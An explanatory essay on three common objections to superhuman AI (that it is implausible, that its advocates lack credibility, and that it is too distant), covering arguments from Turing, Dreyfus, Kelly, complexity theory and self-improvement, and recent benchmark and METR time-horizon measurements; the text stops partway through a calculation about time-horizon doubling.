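# Objections that superhuman AI is implausible, poorly vouched for or too distant, and how to answer them

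## The three objections and what each one denies

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans at most intellectual tasks. The idea is nearly as old as the field. In the 1960s, the British mathematician I.J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Nobody has built superhuman AI, but several large companies are trying to, and some of their employees say that success could kill everyone. People have long raised three objections to such claims: that the machine cannot exist, that the people who predict it are not credible, and that it is too far off to matter now.

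### The claim and the people on each side

Public debate more often uses the word superintelligence, usually for a more capable system. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that petitions for a halt to its development, reserves the word for AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, met by AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Authors differ on which people and how much of the work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, requires AI to match a human expert on basically any cognitive task.

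Whether current AI systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that they already are AGI, because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five families of definition. The claim held under performance-based definitions. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, psychometric profiles or the efficiency of learning new skills. Under economic definitions it could not be decided, because there was not enough evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results are better evidence that the choice of definition can change the answer than of how today's systems would score.

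An advocate here is someone who argues that superhuman AI is possible and that its risks deserve attention now. A skeptic doubts one or more of those claims, and the label carries no judgment. The gravest risk advocates have in mind is existential, meaning human extinction or a loss of human control over the future that is about as severe and permanent. Advocates include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who warns in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives; Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Two months later Alexandr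 Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. The skeptics include Yann LeCun, who used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, along with linguists, technology critics and socialist essayists who agree on little else.

Advocates do not all claim the same thing either. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides a common form of their position into three predictions: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, the feedback loop will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Each prediction combines a view about where AI is heading with one about speed and scale, and a listener can accept the direction but reject the speed.

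### The implausibility objection

The implausibility objection is that superhuman AI is incoherent, impossible or out of reach of present methods. The best case for it starts from the fact that nobody has a design for a machine that beats the best people across most intellectual work. The companies train ever larger language models and hope that the models will work out the missing steps and program their own successors. To do so, the models would already need much of the ability in dispute. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) writes of superintelligent machines that "we don't even know if they're possible."

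The charge of incoherence is usually aimed at the term AGI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards; an ordinary computer beats him easily. A definition of AGI based on human ability is therefore not general, they say, and no finite machine could meet a definition that requires strong performance on everything computable. The paper, which LeCun co-wrote, is sometimes awkward for skeptics to cite, because it proposes replacing AGI with another goal, an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they do.

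Impossibility is a stronger claim, since it rules out every method, including those nobody has thought of. Few people hold it without reservation. Bengio separately addresses the milder view that machines may reach human level but never pass it.

Newport's main complaint is about present methods. He thinks that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough and that the companies still need many key innovations to reach their goal. This version of the objection is the easiest to defend, and it also denies the least. It would still be true if someone discovered a different technique next year that brought superhuman AI close.

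### The credibility objection

Most people cannot inspect a frontier model, so they take much of the case for danger on trust, and advocates invite them to. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, calling for a ban on superintelligence, asked how many more of the industry's own engineers and scientists would need to give warning. When the evidence is testimony, listeners may fairly ask who pays the witnesses, what they know, whom they associate with and how similar testimony turned out in the past. The credibility objection is that people who predict or warn of superhuman AI are not trustworthy by these standards. The technology critic Paris Marx asks in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, "Should we really trust those sensationalist warnings?"

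The most common version in the autumn of 2026 is conflict of interest. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction can double as an advertisement for the technology's power. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) reported that social media users were similarly suspicious of Wang, pointing out that he runs the Meta division competing to build superintelligence. The objection doesn't always allege lying. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith but still calls their warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds the hype it depends on.

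Other critics question the speakers' expertise. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, finds it odd that a junior researcher of 27 set off a political scramble, and complains that AI researchers' view of the human mind conflicts with that of the people who study it. Others object to the circles the speakers belong to. Seymour ties Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in extinction risks, and Newport calls the Anthropic employees who spoke out "far too weird" to act reasonably.

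The last version appeals to the record of past predictions about AI. Ball recalls that in the 1950s some of the field's founders expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades, and that no computer beat the world chess champion until 1997. Arguments from the record depend on a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new claim is to be true. A homeowner wondering whether a new kitchen will be ready by Christmas can look at kitchen projects in general or at this builder's last five jobs, and may get different answers. Predictions about AI likewise look doubtful when judged by the hopes of the 1950s and might look better when judged by another set, and the cases themselves don't determine which set to use.

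None of these versions of the objection bears on the machine itself. A likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A street is almost always wet after rain, and street cleaners leave it wet on perhaps one dry morning in ten, so a wet street favors rain by about ten to one. If an executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the ratio is one, and the warning should not change the listener's odds. It would count against the claim only if people with nothing dangerous were more likely to give it than people with something dangerous. The executive's interest alone can therefore make the warning worthless as evidence, but it can't make the warning evidence against the claim. Aguilera Briones says something similar of definitions, that a criterion proposed by a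 party that profits from the verdict is "not thereby false", though it is no longer independent.

### The timing objection

The timing objection accepts that superhuman AI may come and may even be dangerous, but denies that the prospect deserves attention or money today. Regulators and researchers have limited hours, existing systems already harm people, and safety work on a machine nobody can yet describe will probably fit the real one badly. In a 2015 interview quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), the computer scientist Michael Littman likened designing specific safeguards to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars".

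Some who make the objection forecast that superhuman AI is decades or centuries away. Better forecasts can answer that. Others say that the date is unknowable. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite the researcher Andrew Ng for the view that the future is too uncertain for such concerns to be worth weighing. The two versions conflict, because someone who cannot tell when superhuman AI will arrive has no grounds for saying that it is far off.

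The version about present harms needs no date. Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, who worries that rules built around a "future fantasy" will neglect the technology already in use. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the reasoning out in premises, under the name of the Distraction Argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI.
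2. If the talk has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

None of the argument's premises includes a probability or a year. They could all be true even if superhuman AI were five years away, and proving them would not show that the danger is small. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so this reconstruction of a skeptical argument comes partly from the other side of the debate.

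### How speakers run them together

Each objection can be true even if the other two are false. Goldfeder and colleagues want superhuman performance, but their co-author LeCun considers fears of an AI takeover overblown and told TVW that centralized control of AI is the biggest danger. Seymour trusts that the speakers are sincere but rejects what they say, because he holds that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Littman accepts in his comparison that cars will come. Two of the objections do contradict each other in their strongest forms, because superhuman AI can't be both impossible and a century away. A speaker can still honestly offer both by arguing that it is impossible and that, even if it isn't, it is too distant to worry about.

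Critics often leave out the "even if" between these objections. In his Prospect essay, Ball starts with the standing of the people who gave the warning, moves to the harms of existing systems and the charge of distraction, and later calls AGI, as the industry describes it, "scientifically meaningless". Newport goes from "no idea how" to "possibly impossible" to "many innovations away" in a few sentences, and ends his post with the weirdness of the people involved. A reader can finish such a piece sure that superhuman AI is a fantasy but unable to say which step established that.

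A reply aimed at the wrong step of an argument accomplishes little. Suppose an advocate answers Ball by pointing to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Ball has already named Hinton and conceded that he is not a minor figure. The reply leaves Ball's argument intact, because the harms of today's systems and the emptiness of a definition don't depend on who raised the alarm. An exchange under Newport's post went wrong in a different way. One reader answered the claim about missing innovations by citing the steep rise in 2026 in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language. Another replied that benchmarks check knowledge, not raw intelligence. The scores were relevant to whether present methods were still making progress, but the second reader doubted that the test measured the right thing at all.

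Sometimes the two sides disagree about which objection is being made. When the blogger Scott Alexander accused the psychologist Steven Pinker of personal attacks on people worried about AI, Pinker answered that he had mainly offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been dishonorable.

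### Yampolskiy's taxonomy

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, is the fullest early attempt to sort the objections, with several dozen grouped into six categories. Its subject is wider than superhuman AI, so many of the objections it collects concern whether a powerful system would be dangerous once it existed.

| Category | Typical entries | Place of the three objections |
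|---|---|---|
| Priorities | "Too Far"; "Something Else is More Important"; "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" | Most of the timing objection; the present-methods version of implausibility |
| Technical | "Superintelligence is Impossible"; "We can Always just Turn it Off" | The impossibility version of implausibility |
| AI safety | "AI Safety Can't be Done Today"; "AI Can't be Safe" | Littman's form of the timing objection |
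| Ethical | "Let the Smarter Beings Win"; "Let's Gamble" | None |
| Biased | "AI Safety Researchers are Non-Coders"; "Keep it Quiet" | The expertise version of credibility |
| Miscellaneous | "AI Regulation Will Prevent Problems" | None |

Yampolskiy places doubt about present methods among the objections about priorities because he treats it as related to "Too Far", reasoning that if no one knows how to build superhuman AI, it will arrive late. That is a fair reading of some skeptics, but it turns a claim about what language models can do into a claim about dates. His reply to the impossibility objection also changes the question. He notes that most people who raise it allow a very small probability, and argues that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against skepticism. That is advice on how to act under uncertainty, and it gives a doubter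 no reason to think superhuman AI is possible.

Yampolskiy is an advocate and acknowledges his bias as a safety researcher who stands to benefit if the field flourishes. His paper likens denial of AI risk to denial of climate change, labels one of its six categories "biased", and proposes ways to reduce skepticism. It also applies the credibility objection to the skeptics, sorting them into types such as "Non-Experts", "Wrong Experts" and "Ignorant of Literature". It charges AI researchers and technology executives with a conflict of interest, because their careers and stock options give them reason to call their products safe. Five years later, Serazio and Seymour find that the same industry has a commercial motive for calling its products deadly.

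## Arguments about whether superhuman AI is possible

If someone proved that superhuman AI is impossible, the other two objections would be unnecessary, because there would be no danger to warn about and no reason to argue over when it would arrive. People were looking for such a proof before the field was called artificial intelligence. Most of their arguments rule out something narrower, such as a machine that never makes mistakes or one particular way of programming.

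### Nine objections from 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. An interrogator questions a person and a machine without seeing them, and the machine does well if the interrogator often mistakes it for the person. Turing then answered nine objections. Some have few defenders now, such as the claim that God gives souls only to humans and the worry that telepathy could undermine the test. The objection that a machine could write a sonnet but feel nothing is still popular, but it matters less for superhuman AI because a machine can outperform people at a task whether or not it feels anything.

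The Lovelace objection is that a computer can originate nothing and can do only what people know how to order it to do. Ada Lovelace wrote this in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. Turing replied that she had no evidence that the Engine could do more, but that this did not show that no machine could. His own machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out what his instructions implied. He also proposed writing a simple program, something like a child's mind, and teaching it. Its teacher would know little about what was going on inside it. Language models fit that description well. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody specifies or fully understands how the trained model answers a question.

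The mathematical objection starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent logical system above a certain power contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing proved a related result about computers, that for each machine there are yes-or-no questions about the behavior of machines that it will answer wrongly or never answer. Objectors argue that the human mind can see the right answer and therefore surpasses every machine. Turing replied that nobody had shown the mind to be free of similar limits. People often answer wrongly too, and outdoing one machine on a question doesn't mean outdoing all of them, since another machine may get that question right.

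The physicist Roger Penrose later suggested that human thought may be a kind of computation that no ordinary computer can carry out (Michael Guerzhoy, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, 2026). Gödel's theorems alone cannot establish this claim about brains. A reader who commented on Newport's 2026 post went further and argued from the same theorems that superintelligence is impossible "by any definition". His reasoning is good against a machine that never errs and beats humans in every area. But he allowed that a machine could make fewer mistakes than people and outperform them in most economically valuable work, so he conceded that superhuman AI is possible, though he declined to call it superintelligent.

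The argument from various disabilities takes the form "you will never make a machine do X". Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humor, learning from experience, using words properly and enjoying strawberries and cream. He wrote that people rarely supported such claims and probably generalized from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, inflexible and built for one purpose. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He attributed many of the limitations of early machines to their very small storage.

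A conclusion can be true even if someone reached it by generalizing too quickly. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and he described two of his own analogies as recitations that tend to produce belief. His paper does not establish that a machine can do any particular thing, but it is still the best short answer to people who think that a machine obviously cannot.

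### Skills that nobody can write down as rules

Another of the nine objections says that no list of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation. A driver may know to stop at red and go at green, but a faulty signal can show both. Turing agreed, but denied that this showed people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which people consciously apply, from laws of behavior, which describe how a person's body works whether or not the person knows them. A person can lack a complete set of rules and still obey such laws. Turing added that failing to find these laws does not show that there are none. For example, he had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to work out from its outputs what it would return for a new number.

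The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much fuller case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He began with human skills such as driving. A learner shifts gears at the speeds an instructor has given, but an experienced driver shifts by feel and could not state the rule, if there is one. Dreyfus held that this feel depends on having a body and purposes, and on a background of everyday know-how too large and too tied to context to spell out. The AI programs of his day applied explicit rules to explicit facts, so he concluded that such programs would not reach human intelligence. His opponents' confident predictions for them mostly failed.

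Dreyfus was largely right about those programs, but his argument depends on programmers having to supply the rules. They don't have to for a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that training changes until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A network can learn to recognize a face even though nobody can say how people do it. The computer still follows exact rules of arithmetic, but these are laws of behavior in the 1950 sense, and none of them is about faces.

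In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks escaped his original argument, but he questioned whether networks without human bodies and needs would generalize from examples as people do. That doubt is still reasonable, but settling it takes experiments with trained systems, and no result so far shows that a body is necessary for most intellectual work.

### Intelligence has many dimensions

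Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He described intelligence as a bundle of many abilities that differs from mind to mind. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no human can do, but nobody thinks this settles which is smarter. He concluded that no machine can rank above humans in intelligence, because no single scale ranks these bundles. Steven Pinker reasoned similarly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He described intelligence as a set of mechanisms that need particular knowledge for particular goals, and thought it was a mistake to ask when AI would exceed the human level.

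The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow, because people can compare sets of abilities without a single scale. If one decathlete beats another in all ten events, she is the better decathlete however anyone weights the events. Similarly, if a machine does better than a person on every task in a list, it scores higher on any weighted average with positive weights. Superhuman AI requires less, since it has to win at most intellectual tasks, not all of them. A machine that beats the best people at eight tasks out of ten meets that standard, although someone who cares only about the other two may not consider it better.

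Kelly has a better point about trade-offs. Engineers usually cannot improve every property of a design at once, and a mind built for one purpose may be worse at another. But one system can contain several specialized programs and pass each problem to the one that suits it. Goldfeder and colleagues, who insist on specialization, still aim for superhuman performance.

The argument does count against treating a gain in one ability as a gain in all of them, as some advocates do. A system that proves difficult theorems may still be bad at running a laboratory or judging whom to trust. Pinker adds that intelligence cannot substitute for knowledge that only experiments provide. Neither point is a reason to think that the number of tasks at which machines outperform people must stay small.

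### A proof that learning human behavior is infeasible

In the most ambitious recent argument, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claim to prove mathematically that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). A problem is intractable in this sense if the resources needed to solve it grow astronomically as the problem gets larger, so no one could feasibly build such AI this way. The group accepts that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore does not call human-like AI impossible in principle.

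They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect examples of human behavior, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and must find a program, within a fixed size limit, that behaves in a human-like way. The program only has to beat chance by a small margin. If a situation allows 1,024 possible responses and a human might give eight of them, random choice succeeds about 0.78 percent of the time. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, provided it does not shrink too quickly, and the engineer need not succeed every time.

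The proof then runs by contradiction:

1. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. It supplies samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and a promise that one of two things is true: either a small, efficient program predicts every answer, or no program of that size does appreciably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which.
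2. Suppose that a fast method existed for the engineer's problem. Someone could feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and human responses.
3. The method would produce programs, and that person could test them on fresh samples. If one clearly beat the coin toss, the perfect program must exist. If none did after many attempts, it almost certainly does not.
4. The fast method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. So no such method exists.

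Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", with errors that no amount of progress can keep small. They expect it to stop resembling people under rigorous testing.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) replies that the error is in the second step. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a fast program can generate. Human behavior is one highly structured pattern. A person's chess moves, for instance, have to follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn human behavior quickly and still fail on the patterns that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. The proof shows that some patterns are infeasible to learn, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behavior is one of them.

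He also showed that the same reasoning would rule out tasks known to be feasible. The mathematics does not change if "recognizing the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labeled photographs, replaces "behaving like a human" throughout. The argument would then imply that learning to classify those pictures is infeasible, yet programs have learned to do it. The substitution also works for sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is clearly tractable.

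A repair would first need a mathematical definition of human-like behavior. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure suited to images, and a method suited to human behavior might exist too. Guerzhoy considers one way around these difficulties, which is that people can carry out algorithms whose outputs are very hard to predict, such as those used in cryptography, so perhaps that part of their behavior is unlearnable. But people would normally need pen and paper to do this, and a record of the intermediate steps could make the learning easier. The algorithms probably also exist as computer code that a system could learn from directly.

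Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is feasible, and he agrees with his opponents that no one has proved it inevitable, so their objection to calling it inevitable stands. Their evidence from behavior is weaker, because a chatbot answers an ordinary question appropriately far more often than a random string of letters would. They can reply that the question was too simple or the test too lax, but then it is hard to say what performance would count against them.

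Even if the proof were sound, it would not rule out superhuman AI, because it is about behavior that resembles a human's. A chess program can beat the world champion with moves that no human would consider. Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to capacities such as language and reasoning, but a machine could also reason better than people by reasoning differently.

### Runaway self-improvement

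I.J. Good supposed that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this step in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), where he argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the hypothesis requires fast growth to continue for a long time, and that such growth usually slows. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One slow step, such as building a chip factory, can hold up a process even if everything else speeds up. Physical limits eventually stop improvements in hardware. Large increases in computing power have also often improved performance only modestly. In chess, exponential growth in computing has produced roughly steady gains in playing strength.

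In a simple model of self-improvement, the outcome depends on how the gains change from round to round. Suppose the first round raises a system's ability by 10 points and each later round achieves half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20. If each round achieves as much as the last, the total grows without limit, and if each achieves more, growth accelerates. Turing described ideas in a similar way, comparing a mind to an atomic pile, where a disturbance dies away if the pile is below a critical size and keeps growing if it is above that size.

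Advocates reply that AIs that do research could be copied. Ideas may get harder to find, but a thousand times as many researchers might find them anyway, and might finish each round sooner. The objection about bottlenecks applies here too, since the copies would still have to wait for experiments and new machines. Neither side can derive the rate of return from first principles. Thorstad is right at least that anyone who predicts an explosion has to give evidence that returns will hold up.

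His conclusion does not rule out superhuman AI. A system that started at the level of the best humans and gained only 20 points would still be better than them. Human engineers could also make a system superhuman without it improving itself at all. An advocate who stops arguing for an intelligence explosion does lose a reason to expect sudden change, and with it part of the case for urgency.

### What the existence of brains shows

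Advocates have a positive argument that rests on few assumptions. Human brains are physical systems that produce intelligence. A machine could also do whatever brains do that matters for intellectual work, and there is no reason to think the best human performance is the limit. In a comment under an earlier essay by Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a safety researcher who doubts that language models can reach superhuman AI argued that brains work by algorithms nobody has yet discovered, and that running those algorithms on chips would allow large gains in speed and scale.

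Penrose rejects the step from brains to machines. An older objection to that step is that nerves vary continuously while digital computers move in discrete steps. Turing answered it with the example of an analog calculator that gives a slightly different value for pi each time. A digital computer cannot predict which value will come up, but it can choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14 and nearby values with suitable probabilities, and no interrogator could tell the difference. A machine therefore need not copy a brain neuron by neuron to perform as well as one.

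The claim that AI has no ceiling at the human level is easier to defend. The human brain has to fit in a skull and run on the energy in food, and computers face neither restriction. Speed alone could make an AI superhuman at some tasks. A program that matched a good engineer but worked ten times as fast would finish a year's work in a little over five weeks, and no human could keep up with it.

The argument also weakens claims of intractability. Guerzhoy observes in his 2026 taxonomy that the Earth is a physical system and has already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures were computationally intractable, either a widely held assumption in computer science would be false or something exponentially unlikely would have happened on Earth. The history of life is weaker evidence about what engineers can build, because evolution had a whole planet and billions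 of years, which no company has.

The same gap between what is possible and what is practical limits the whole argument from the existence of brains. Another reader of Newport's essay objected that if brains are physical, mind reading should be possible too, yet nobody seems close to achieving it. Van Rooij and colleagues make a similar point by quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who said that flying pigs are also possible in principle. Pointing to the brain doesn't answer the question of how anyone would build superhuman AI. The existence of brains doesn't show which algorithm to write or what it would cost to run, and it is compatible with superhuman AI arriving in five years or five hundred.

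### Whether language models are the wrong path

Most informed skeptics in 2025 and 2026 accept that some machine might become superhuman but deny that language models will. Newport compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, who discussed the dangers of superintelligence at length without saying how anyone would build it, to a speaker at a bioethics conference who explains how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus when the audience would first want to know why anyone expected to clone one. The usual answer is that AI will build better AI. Newport regards this as "rhetorical sleight-of-hand", because it assumes that a machine that does not exist will work out how to build superintelligence.

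Advocates should accept that demand for an explanation, but some of the evidence Newport offered with it is out of date. Soon after Yudkowsky's 2025 book appeared, Newport wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond simple demonstrations. By September 2026 he was describing agents that run on language models as a common technology that millions of software developers used daily. Writing useful software is still some way from designing a better AI system, so his main claim still stands, though with less support than before.

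Yann LeCun argues that intelligence needs a world model, an internal representation of how things behave that lets a system predict the effects of its actions, and that language models do not have one. Guerzhoy interprets this as a claim about learning. Mathematical results suggest that a large enough neural network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, presumably including world models, so the remaining doubt is whether training on text will produce one. He finds that a surprising number of arguments against language models come down to the same question, including some that seem to be about what any computer could do.

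Newport's doubts about language models are reasonable and may be right. But he also points out that AI includes more than language models, and that many of the most impressive systems, such as those that drive cars or study proteins, have little to do with them. If so, language models could fall short without AI as a whole falling short. The safety researcher who commented on Newport's earlier essay shares his doubts, but argued that if language models cannot reach superintelligence, researchers will look for something that can. Nobody knows how long that search would take, which is a reason to doubt confident predictions of either an early or a late arrival.

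Claims about methods can also be proved wrong. LeCun's claim would be in serious doubt if a system trained on text alone could predict the results of actions in unfamiliar physical situations as reliably as people do, on problems written after its training ended. The claim that scaling will not be nearly enough would be wrong if larger models of the present kind outperformed the best humans at most intellectual tasks with no new techniques. A high score on one benchmark would not be enough to undermine either claim. Advocates who think present methods suffice should also say what would count against their view. One obvious test is whether several generations of much larger models fail to improve on new kinds of problem.

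Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a language model. Developers now train models on images as well as text, reward them for solving problems and connect them to other software. If such a system succeeded, a skeptic could credit the additions and say that the prediction about language models still held. An advocate could just as easily call any system that succeeded a language model.

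Arguments of principle can rebut the claim that superhuman AI is impossible, and on present evidence no sound argument rules it out. But they can't establish when it will arrive or how likely it is. The safety researcher who argued from the brain also said that 50-50 was a reasonable guess for superintelligence within 20 years, but he had to base that guess on other evidence, namely technologies that had once seemed like science fiction and the opinions of experts who disagree. Newport's estimate that such a machine is "many, many key technical innovations away" needs the same kind of evidence.

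## What measurements of current systems show

If someone calls superhuman AI implausible because no machine can do a certain task, one machine that does the task refutes that claim. Answering the timing objection also requires a rate of progress and an estimate of how much progress remains before AI is superhuman, and researchers disagree about how to measure either.

### Two tests that went from near zero to near perfect

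In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level math problems. At the time, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show which models are better.

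The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. That is a bad error rate for a test people had been citing for a year, but it can't explain the rise in scores. Even if 42% of Tier 4 problems had errors, and the 2025 model had wrongly lost credit on every one of them, it would still have scored below half. Anyone who said in 2025 that language models could never solve such problems was wrong. But these problems have definite answers that a computer can check, unlike much of a mathematician's work.

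ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar on the spot. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, puts the system into small game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules by acting. People can solve all of the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On September 3 the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

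The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The foundation's Standard harness treats every company's model alike, while its Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage context, the record of earlier events that a model can draw on. The lower score is the right one for comparing models, but the higher one is more relevant to whether a machine can do the task at all, because the supporting software is also part of the machine. Neither score shows superhuman performance, since people solve every environment too. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

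Faults in other benchmarks make old scores hard to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software repair. At least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the test's problems in training. Faulty checks lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so nobody can tell from a score alone which error was larger.

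Even a sound test doesn't measure ability on a uniform scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts this with temperature, where one more degree is always the same amount of heat. One more point on a benchmark may be a small gain in ability or a very large one. High scores can also mean little outside the test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks.

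Low scores need the same caution, because people who design benchmarks look for problems that present models fail. On GDPx, a benchmark that Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) released in November, the best model scores only 12% across fields such as chip design, finance and law. A skeptic could cite that as a sign of how much models still can't do, but scores on both Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 started lower.

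### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, found a way to compare models across tests of very different difficulty. It grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

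1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates.
2. It runs the AI model six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The 50% horizon, h, is the human time at which the chance of success is one half, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

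*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). With so few long tasks, a few results can change the estimate a lot. In May METR put the next leading model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least 16 hours" and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Lee quotes David Rein of METR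 calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

### From twelve hours to a working month

People extrapolate from these figures anyway. A full-time working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times the 12-hour horizon of February 2026, so the horizon would have to double about 3.8 times to reach a month.

How long that takes depends on which doubling time is used. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The longer estimate is still a little shorter than the seven months that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated about four months. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the confidence interval.

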